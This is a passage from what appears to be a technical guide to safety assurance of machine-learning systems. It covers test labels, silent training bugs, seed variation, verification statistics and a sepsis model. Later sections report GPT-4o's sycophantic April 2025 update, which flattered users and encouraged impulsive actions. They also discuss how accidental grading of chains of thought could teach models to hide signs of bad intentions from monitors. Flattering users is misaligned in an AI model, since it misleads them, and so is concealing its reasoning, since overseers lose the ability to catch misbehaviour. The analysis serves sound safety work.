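Developers should take particular care when changing test labels, because correcting only the labels that a detector disagrees with can inflate its score. Suppose a detector agrees with the labels on 9,700 of 10,000 signs. The developers review the 300 disagreements, find that the detector was right and the label wrong in 100 of them, and raise the score from 97% to 98%. If the detector and the label are both wrong on 50 of the 9,700 signs that nobody reviewed, the true score is 97.5%. The people who correct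 test labels should therefore check agreements as well as disagreements, without seeing the detector's answers.

Labelling rules will change during the work. Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle theirs in advance, but new borderline cases forced repeated revisions, and the annotators had to recheck images they had already labelled. The plan should name the person who may change a rule and require labels made under the old rule to be rechecked. It should also require that every replaced label be kept, with the reason for its replacement.

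## Finding defects in training

A detector can still perform badly after a team has corrected every label and removed every duplicate. The program that resizes the pictures may shift them relative to their bounding boxes. The optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters, may fail to adjust some parameters, or the loss function may reward the wrong behaviour. These faults seldom stop the program, and the loss usually still falls because a partly broken model can learn a lot.

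*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems that Amazon's engineers found in September and October 2026, when they tested the software for training five newly released language models. Of these, 32 were silent: training continued without an error message. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the team's own checks for stable training.

### Six kinds of training defect

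| Defect | Signal | Check | When to stop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code or preprocessing | Odd starting loss, slow learning, or nothing visible | Fit one small batch; look at the pictures as the model receives them; test learned rules | The batch loss stays above a tenth of its starting value after 200 steps, or someone confirms that the run broke a rule | Fix the code and restart from before the fault |
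| Silent numerical error | Usually none in the loss | Compare one training step with a slower, more precise calculation | The difference exceeds four times the normal noise | Use higher precision or correct the operation, then repeat the affected steps |
| Overfitting: the model memorises its training pictures | Training loss falls while validation loss rises | Compare the two after every pass through the data | No improvement in validation loss for five passes | Return to the best saved model; add data or use a simpler model |
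| Underspecification: models that test alike behave differently in use | Equal averages, unequal results in fog or at night | Repeat the training with several random seeds and compare by condition | Any run breaks the limit for a safety-critical condition | Add data and requirements for that condition |
| Wrong objective or grader | Reward rises while independent measures stand still or get worse | Read the best-rewarded outputs; test with measures that training did not use | A safety measure gets worse, or the grader receives something it should not see | Correct the objective and retrain from before the fault |
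| Fault inherited from pre-trained weights | Odd starting loss; errors typical of the old task | Compare the loaded weights with the original file; train a second model from other weights | Any unexplained mismatch, or worse results in a safety-critical condition | Start from other weights |

The batch limit and the factor of four come from published tools. The others are examples, and each plan needs its own.

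Studies from 2018 to 2020 grouped training faults into faults in the model, the inputs, the training settings and the use of graphics processors (GPUs), according to *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026). In 2021, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues introduced AUTOTRAINER, which monitors a training run for five common problems and tries to repair them. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) added a catalogue of faults with automatic checks.

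Newer work concentrates on silent errors, which leave no obvious symptom. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors with known causes. The user's own code caused 32% of them and the training framework another 32%. Most of the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware and compilers. A team that reviews only its own code would miss the source of about two-thirds of these errors.

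### Fitting one small batch

The cheapest check takes a few minutes. For the stop-sign detector, it could go like this:

1. Choose 16 pictures, half of them with stop signs, and turn off random cropping and similar alterations.
2. Draw the labelled boxes on the pictures exactly as the model receives them, after all the resizing.
3. Calculate the loss before training. A classifier that knows nothing and has $C$ classes to choose from should have a cross-entropy loss of about $\ln C$, which is 3.76 for 43 classes. A much higher value means that the model starts out confidently wrong.
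4. Train on these 16 pictures alone for up to 200 steps. The loss should fall to a tenth of its starting value or less.
5. If it does not, stop and look for the cause. For example, the learning rate may be zero, or the optimiser may hold the parameters of an older version of the model.

The drawing in step 2 matters because a large model can memorise wrong labels for 16 pictures as easily as right ones. If every box were 20 pixels too far left, the detector would still pass step 4.

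Gwardys tested this check, fitting one batch, by planting 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working models. It exposed 24% of the 1,411 faulty versions. The loss can still fall with many of the bugs, such as one that hides half of the input from the model. A set of 18 quick checks exposed 78% of the faulty versions, and it did equally well on 191 models not used to design it.

One of those checks replaces the first picture in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the results for the other pictures stay the same, as they should. It exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in a widely used library, whose result for one picture depended on the others in the batch. A classifier with such a bug would give different results in a laboratory that tests pictures four at a time than in a car that processes one frame at a time.

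The 78% applies to bugs that the checks were designed to find. Real errors are harder to find, and only three of the 18 silent training errors in the study by Jiang and colleagues were of a kind that a test of the model before training could detect. A plan should require the batch test before every long run because it uses few resources, but most silent errors can be found only by checking the training itself.

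### Rules that a healthy run obeys

Jiang and colleagues built such a check, called TrainCheck. It learns rules from training programs that work, such as the official examples that come with a framework, and tests whether a new run obeys them:

1. The tool runs the healthy programs and records the function calls and the changes to the model and the optimiser.
2. It generates candidate rules from templates, for instance "these two values are always equal" or "this call always changes the parameters".
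3. For each candidate, it separates the cases in which the rule held from those in which it failed, and looks for a condition that explains the difference. It drops the rule if it finds none.
4. During the new run, it tests each rule whenever its condition applies and reports violations.

The method depends on the search for conditions, as the training of BLOOM-176B shows. Engineers trained this language model on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. They split most layers across several GPUs, but each GPU kept its own copy of some small layers, and these copies had to stay identical. Because of a bug, only the first GPU limited the size of updates to these layers. The copies drifted apart while loss and accuracy looked normal. The engineers noticed after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

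The rule "parameters are equal on all GPUs" is false for most of the model. It failed 38 times for every time it held in the healthy runs, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for parameters not marked as split. By applying it only to those parameters, TrainCheck caught the bug one step after the faulty limit first took effect. Two GPUs were enough to learn the rule.

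Jiang and colleagues then reproduced 20 real silent errors, 14 of them new and six from their collection of 88. TrainCheck detected 18, all within one training step of the fault. Methods that monitor the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradients (the calculated directions in which to change the parameters) detected two, both in models that had stopped learning. A tool that checks the shapes of inputs and outputs detected one. An alarm counted only if the corrected version of the program did not also trigger it.

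The two errors that TrainCheck missed were a wrong count of the total training steps, which ended training early, and a corrupted saved model. The 20 test cases were not a random sample of silent errors, and even if they had been, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The tool also needs examples that use the same features as the program being checked. Only one of 15 tutorials for a popular framework used a particular type of layer, so rules learned from a few tutorials chosen at random would usually miss a bug in that layer.

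The false alarm rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six healthy programs. Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%. Someone still has to read the alarms. In one real case, 52 of 100 reported violations pointed to the fault, and the other 48 came from peculiarities of the healthy example, such as a setting of exactly 0.5.

A team cannot use rules learned from healthy examples to discover that it has chosen the wrong loss function. If those examples all minimise the average error, a detector trained to give a missed stop sign the same weight as a missed parking sign will satisfy every rule.

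### Numerical errors and normal noise

Large training runs often store numbers in short formats to save memory, and rounding in these formats can erase weight updates. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step did not. The run stored its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate was 0.000005, and the optimiser changes each weight by roughly that amount per step. A weight of 0.02 would need a change about twelve times as large to round to the next value, so it stays the same. The usual fix is to keep a second, more precise copy of the weights and apply the updates to that copy.

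To find such errors, the Amazon team runs one training step twice, once with the software under test and once with a slow, precise reference, and compares the gradients $g$ and $g_{\text{ref}}$ for each part of the model:

$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

Rounding makes $s$ larger than zero even when nothing is wrong, so the team first measures two kinds of noise. $F_1$ is the difference between two runs of the same program, and $F_2$ is the difference between the reference in low and in high precision. A part of the model fails if

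$$s > 4\max(F_1, F_2)$$

In runs without known defects, $s$ reached at most 3.44 times the noise. Wen and colleagues add that where a defective step failed, $s$ was at least 4.35 times the noise. A step can only fail if $s$ exceeds 4 times the noise, so the second figure gives no information about defects that stayed below that limit. *TTrace* (2025) instead derives its threshold from a mathematical bound on the rounding errors.

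Comparing a difference in loss with the normal variation between runs can also reveal other defects. When one run resumed after an interruption, its loss differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, while uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. The larger difference arose because the optimiser's step count had been lost.

Two of the team's practices belong in any plan. If a check's tolerance could hide a fault, the engineers plant that fault in a copy of the input and accept the check only if it detects the fault. They also never record an incomplete comparison as a pass.

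### Training loss and validation loss

Overfitting needs no special software. The team sets aside part of the development data as a validation set, trains on the rest, and calculates the loss on both after each pass. With invented figures, the record might look like this:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
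| 25 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

After 20 passes through the training images, the detector keeps improving on them but gets worse on held-out images. A team that ends training after five passes without improvement on the held-out images would stop at pass 25 and go back to the model saved at pass 20. If the loss stays high on both sets, the model is too simple or the code has a bug.

The comparison does not reveal overfitting if the validation set contains near copies of the training pictures, because the validation loss then keeps falling while the detector memorises individual signs. The team therefore has to split the data by physical sign here as well.

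Like average precision, the average validation loss can hide a problem with stop signs. If all 43 classes have a loss of 0.46 and the loss for stop signs then doubles, the average rises by only 0.011. The detector team should plot the loss for stop signs separately and use that curve as well as the average to decide when to stop training.

### Several seeds, compared by condition

A random seed is a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. It should not matter to safety, but the data often leave room for several solutions, and the seed may decide which one the model reaches. To find out, a team trains the same model several times, changes only the seed, and counts the misses in each condition. Here are three runs, again with invented figures, tested on 2,000 different signs:

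| Run | Missed in clear daylight (of 1,800) | Missed in rain at night (of 100) | Missed when half hidden (of 100) | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 10 | 16 | 4.0% |
| B | 54 | 20 | 6 | 4.0% |
| C | 54 | 12 | 14 | 4.0% |

If the plan allows the detector to miss up to 15% of signs in each difficult condition, run A fails on hidden signs, run B fails at night, and only run C passes. C may have passed partly by luck, and the team will have to retrain the detector whenever it adds data, which could produce a result like A or B. Adding pictures of both conditions until every run passes is therefore a better repair than releasing C. Before paying for those pictures, the team should repeat the comparison with more signs, since a gap of ten percentage points between two groups of 100 is only about twice the standard error.

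Training runs that use the same seed can still produce different models. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which identical training runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. If a developer trains the detector once with a new technique and once without it, a reported one-point improvement may be noise.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a program trained on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Both strategies earn the same reward during training, so ten seeds might well give ten programs that run right. Only a level with the coin elsewhere can expose the mistake, just as only a stop sign without a painted line can show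 whether the detector relies on the line.

### The development log in AMLAS

In stage 4 of AMLAS, developers keep a log of each decision about the model's structure, learning strategy and settings, and the reasons for it. In the stop-sign example of Paterson and colleagues, the team uses the log to explain why it chose YOLO, a family of object detectors already used in self-driving cars, and to list YOLO's known problems. The team also records each training technique and the improvement that followed. If it combines techniques in a new way, it has to show that they still work together.

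Several candidates meet the requirements on the internal test data, so the team plots missed signs against false detections and chooses the model with the best trade-off. This is a sensible way to balance the two kinds of error, but it would not separate runs A, B and C above, because they have the same total number of misses. Also comparing each model's worst result in any condition would separate them.

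The log's reason for starting from a truck's weights, that the road scenes are similar, is less convincing. Paterson and colleagues expect the old weights to speed up learning without compromising safety. Similar scenes are a good reason to expect faster training, but the log contains no evidence about whether reusing the weights compromises safety.

Reusing a truck's stop-sign detector in a car could cause several problems. A truck's camera sits higher than a car's, so it may see over a parked van that hides the sign from the car. A long-distance truck spends most of its time on motorways, where stop signs are rare, so its detector may have learned to ignore roadside objects that matter in town. The detector's training data may also include pictures that the new team uses for testing.

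To justify the choice, the log should contain at least three more entries:

- A record of the data and labels behind the truck's weights, and a search for overlap with all the test sets.
- Proof that the weights loaded correctly. In the Amazon tests, one program transposed some of the matrices in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and because the matrices were square, nothing looked wrong. The starting loss was 17.08 when it should have been 1.48. Random guessing among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens would have given about 12.2, so a limit on the starting loss would have stopped the run at once. Without one, training continued, the loss fell, and the run passed the checks for stability. The engineers also fill every parameter with an invalid value before loading, so that any weight the program skips is easy to spot.
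- A comparison of several detectors trained from the truck's weights with several trained from other weights, by condition. This uses up some of the computing time that the old weights were supposed to save, but a smaller version of the detector may be enough.

### Plans in place of datasets

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving a reward, often in a simulator. The program's own actions determine which situations it experiences, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The requirements for relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data apply instead to the simulator and the choice of situations, and three plans replace the three datasets.

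Their example is a small delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, keep out of unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle:

- **Training plan.** The vehicle practises in a simulator for 500 episodes with everything in random positions, and the team records successes, collisions and time in unsafe zones. The plan treats the reward only as a sign of whether the vehicle is learning.
- **Internal test plan.** The developers run 1,000 random trials and compare the averages with the requirements.
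- **Verification plan.** A separate team writes this plan and keeps it from the developers. It contains 500 random trials, 250 trials that start close to the obstacle, and a mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour built from 5,000 more.

| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Verification, random start | Verification, start near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
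| Average time in unsafe zones | at most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' test but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to all three plans. The example is a good argument for having people other than the developers choose difficult situations, but passing the developers' test was already weak evidence that the vehicle met its requirements. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 57% and 63%. The test also measured the average time in unsafe zones, while the requirement limits that time on every mission. If 80 missions spent 5 steps there and 20 missions spent 60, the average would be 16, but one mission in five would spend three times the limit there.

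Imrie and colleagues want the reward function in the development log, since a vehicle can earn a high reward by behaving badly. Their own paper contains errors that a second reader could catch. It defines the reward as $R_t = r_t - c_t$, where $r_t$ is the progress towards the goal and $c_t$ is the penalty, but lists the penalty for a collision as $-10$. Subtracting $-10$ adds 10 to the vehicle's reward for each collision. The formulas for the mathematical check also swap the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so they require a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the program had both right, but in another project such errors could just as easily be in the program.

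### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The objective is much harder to write down for a chatbot than for a vehicle. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

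OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.4 and 1.0. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If user ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer gets $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$ and the flattering one gets $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.72$, so training favours the flattering answer even though the main signal hasn't changed.

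Before the release, OpenAI had these signals:

- Its standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

None of the tests OpenAI required before releasing a model measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

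The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. One of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that training had just begun to reward, so that measure would be expected to look good whether or not the answers had improved. A plan should therefore keep some measures out of the reward and use them only for testing. The missing test would have been easy to build. Testers could have asked the model the same question twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and counted how often it agreed both times. Running this test on models trained with and without the new reward, and on a model with all the changes combined, would have shown whether the reward was the cause.

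The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and it promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is an expert's impression. Its safety tests could already block a release, but they mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. In the terms of a safety assurance plan, sycophancy was not listed as a hazard that could block a release.

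### Grading the reasoning by mistake

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and automatic monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. A model could learn to leave such signs out if training rewards or punishes what the reasoning contains, so developers try to hide the reasoning from the graders, the language models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

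In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown models' reasoning to some of the graders used in training. Redwood Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, describes the case and assesses OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had built a program to detect this kind of mistake and used it to search earlier training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

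OpenAI's follow-up looked for damage in three ways:

1. It compared scores from graders that saw the reasoning with scores from graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions.
2. It measured how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. This score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
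3. It ran experiments in which graders deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, for instance to sound more confident. In all but one of them, the pressure affected more samples than in any released model, and it was not enough to change the reasoning substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that serious damage is unlikely, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the news. The remaining doubt is about rare events. If two blind graders disagree 3% of the time, comparing them cannot reveal an effect of 1%. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The model might learn not to mention such wishes, with no change in the average scores or the monitoring score. The reviewer puts the probability of this sort of suppression at perhaps 3%.

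According to the review, this scenario would affect 1.5 in 10,000 attempts, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. The correct figure weakens the argument somewhat, because the argument depends on the amount of affected training still being large compared with published experiments. Outsiders cannot check whether it is, since OpenAI treats the amount of training as a commercial secret. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments with rare statements about bad intentions, which may change faster or slower during training than a confident tone does. It also suggests measuring how strong the pressure was by dividing the average difference between the two graders' rewards by the normal spread of rewards.

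Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' chains of thought to the reward function more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought and went unnoticed through the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

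Performance tests are unlikely to reveal this defect, because the model may answer just as well as before. Engineers can check for it directly by inserting an unusual phrase into the reasoning of some test cases and searching everything the grader receives for that phrase, which is much simpler than investigating afterwards. There should be no matches. A developer could require this result before approving any large training run, and repeat the search whenever the grader or its input format changes.

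## Independent verification and the decision to release

A team usually trains many detectors and keeps the one that does best on the internal test data, so that detector's score on the same data tends to overstate its performance. Suppose 20 detectors each miss 5% of signs, with unrelated errors, and the team tests them all on the same 1,000 signs. By luck, the best of them will appear to miss only about 3.7%. The plan therefore needs another test on data that had no influence on the choice.

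### Tests by people who did not build the detector

Stage 5 of AMLAS tests the chosen model on the verification data. For the stop-sign detector, Hawkins has people outside the development team create this data. Developers who know the test pictures may collect similar ones for training, even if they mean well, and the test would then measure how well they had prepared for it.

Development data should be balanced and complete, but Paterson and colleagues want verification data to contain a disproportionate number of realistic cases likely to cause trouble. They recommend gathering them with "an adversarial mindset". For the stop-sign detector, the testers add pictures from the extremes of each feature, such as the heaviest rain, and combinations of features that trouble human drivers or earlier self-driving cars.

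A verification set of hard cases exposes weaknesses well, but it can't give a failure rate for the road. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that a statistical claim requires tests drawn at random from the situations the system meets in use, in their true proportions. The test equipment must also reproduce the real environment, and somebody must judge each result correctly. A plan therefore needs both a hard set to find weak spots and a random set to estimate how often the detector fails.

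### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Suppose a detector fails on a share $p$ of the signs it meets. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the team has to make this chance 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The inequality turns round because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For small $p$, the answer is close to $3/p$.

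| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% (one sign in 2,000) | 5,990 |

The last row is the limit from the worked example. At 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a test car would have to drive about 300,000 miles to pass 5,990 signs, which is expensive but possible.

A rule that permits no failures also rejects many good detectors. A detector that fails on only 0.1% of signs has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests. If the plan allows one failure, the team needs 473 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The team has to choose the rule before testing starts, because adding tests only after a failure gives a bad detector extra chances to pass.

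The numbers grow quickly when the claim has to hold in every condition. For the 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage, a 1% limit requires

$$1{,}728 \times 299 = 516{,}672$$

independent tests. Even then, about 86 combinations could pass by luck if the detector failed on exactly 1% of signs in all of them. It would be more realistic to run 299 tests in each of the ten or so conditions that the hazard analysis singles out, and to cover the rest with the random sample.

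A camera records 516,672 frames in less than five hours, but frames of the same sign are not independent tests. At about 173 frames per approach, that total would come from about 2,990 approaches, fewer than two per condition. Each test should be one approach to one physical sign, with a single pass or fail result.

### How verification data wear out

Each use of the verification data gives the developers some information. If the testers report that the detector missed signs with snow on them, the developers will add snowy signs to the training data. The next version may pass because it detects snowy signs better in general, or only because it detects the ones in the verification data. In AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues advise teams to analyse the conditions in which a model failed and gather more data for them. This is sensible, but the testers then need new pictures of the same conditions.

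Each new attempt on the same test set gives an unsafe detector another chance to pass by luck, even if the testers report only "fail" after each earlier attempt. An unsafe detector has up to a 5% chance of passing this way. If developers submit ten unsafe detectors whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes can reach $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The plan can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of a false pass, and ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 528 failure-free tests instead of the 299 needed for a single attempt. This works only if the testers reveal nothing except pass or fail.

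### The haze test

Fog is a particular concern for the example car because of its sensors. Hawkins reports a test that simulates fog with artificial haze of increasing strength. The chosen model maintained the required mean average precision of 0.90 up to a perturbation of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues would accept this as evidence of robustness if 0.5 is more than the car should encounter in normal operation.

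To make that comparison, the team has to convert 0.5 into a visibility distance. If 0.5 means that haze replaces half of each pixel's colour, the sign keeps half its contrast. In the standard fog model, a sign 80 metres away loses that much contrast when visibility is about 350 metres, and a sign 20 metres away does when visibility is about 87 metres. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides fog into five classes, and 350 metres falls in the middle one. On this reading, the detector has passed for moderate fog at the distance the requirement sets, but the team doesn't yet know whether it would pass in the two thickest classes.

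Hawkins also wants to show that the detector is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The haze test doesn't show this, because no drivers looked at the same pictures. A fair comparison would also have to include speed, because drivers slow down in fog and so don't need to see the sign from as far away.

### What a proof of robustness covers

Hawkins's team used DeepCert, a method that combines tests with formal verification, which means mathematical proof. A test tries some altered versions of a picture, while a proof covers all of them, up to a stated limit. The usual property is local robustness. For a picture $x_0$ and a limit $\varepsilon$,

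$$\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0)$$

In words, the model's answer stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Many tools prove this by calculating bounds on each layer's output for the whole range of inputs at once. If the bounds are too loose to show whether this is true, the tool splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again, and the number of pieces can double with every split.

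The proof covers one picture and those very similar to it, so it does not show how the program will classify the next sign on the road. It also does not show that the answer is right, because a program that calls every sign a give-way sign is perfectly robust.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the scale of the problems set for verification tools. One set of tasks used two vision transformers, a common type of image model, with about 70,000 parameters each. Its designers made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Each task used one small picture, allowed each colour value to change by at most 1/255 of its range, and gave the tools 100 seconds. The two networks classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a proof of robustness would often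 apply to a wrong answer. Other tasks used traffic-sign classifiers with up to 1.7 million parameters and an older image classifier with 138 million. For larger networks, one of the competing tools can replace the proof with a statistical guarantee.

Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these proofs did not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use, and Bloomfield and Rushby say the same of the object detector in a self-driving car. Haze is easier because one number describes it, whereas arbitrary pixel changes involve thousands or millions. A plan can therefore require proofs about haze, brightness or blur in smaller networks, and should rely on tests for the rest.

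### The Epic sepsis model

Colleagues who test a system may still share its developers' assumptions. The best-documented example is a program that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

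The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures for the second version come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

| | First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | Second version, four health systems, 2023–2025 |
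|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 38,455 hospital stays of 27,697 patients | 227,091 visits and stays |
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC in the outside test | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Sepsis cases found | 33% (843 of 2,552) | 60%, by choice of threshold |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% |

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports the Michigan result. It combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying that a higher alert threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the program would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC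 would have stayed the same because it is calculated across all thresholds.

The labels probably explain part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Wong and colleagues suspect that using antibiotics as an input also contributed. This is a form of data leakage, because doctors order antibiotics after they suspect an infection. Epic used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate the tool, and more records with the same labels would not have exposed either problem.

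Epic's figures for the second version held up much better, and that version beat the first at all four health systems in the study. But to find 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have found fewer cases at Emory's threshold. All four systems had also adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs without that adjustment.

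The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If none of those patients received a usable warning, the program found about 42% of all cases there. A similar problem can arise in testing the stop-sign car. In Hawkins's design, a step before the detector can reject pictures that are too dark or noisy. A tester who leaves rejected pictures out of the count will overstate the car's performance.

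Test results also depend on the unit of evaluation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. When they used each patient's highest relevant score, the AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse has to deal with each alert as it comes, so the hourly result is closer to the nurse's experience. Both results are correct but measure different things, so a plan should specify in advance which one the release depends on.

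### Why testing cannot justify very high confidence

The stop-sign limit of one miss in 2,000 is within reach of testing. The safety of the whole car is another matter. Bloomfield and Rushby start from aircraft, in which a catastrophic failure may occur about once in a billion hours of flight. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for $n$ hours without a failure. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it will run for another $m$ hours without one is

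$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

For $m = n$ this is one half. So even a 50% chance of a billion trouble-free hours requires a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century.

For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, about ten times better than American drivers today, and expect the public to demand more. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion miles without a death. The detector in the example may miss one stop sign per 100,000 miles, which is 10,000 missed signs per billion miles. To meet the target, even if nothing else ever went wrong, only one of those misses could end in a death, so the other parts of the car, or luck, would have to prevent a death in the remaining 9,999.

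Aircraft makers reach their target because, besides testing, their engineers study the design until they have good reason to believe it contains no serious faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if the engineers are 95% confident of this beforehand, $n$ hours without a failure support a prediction of about $10n$ more failure-free hours. An airline can then start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify the next year's operation. This approach requires understanding how the system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned models.

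### Layers of defence around the model

They conclude that safety should depend as little as possible on the learned model. Simpler components, called guards, check what the system does and step in when it is about to break a safety rule. For example, an AI-controlled drone can carry a conventional navigation system that takes over when the drone leaves its permitted airspace. Designers can sometimes change the task to suit the guard, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

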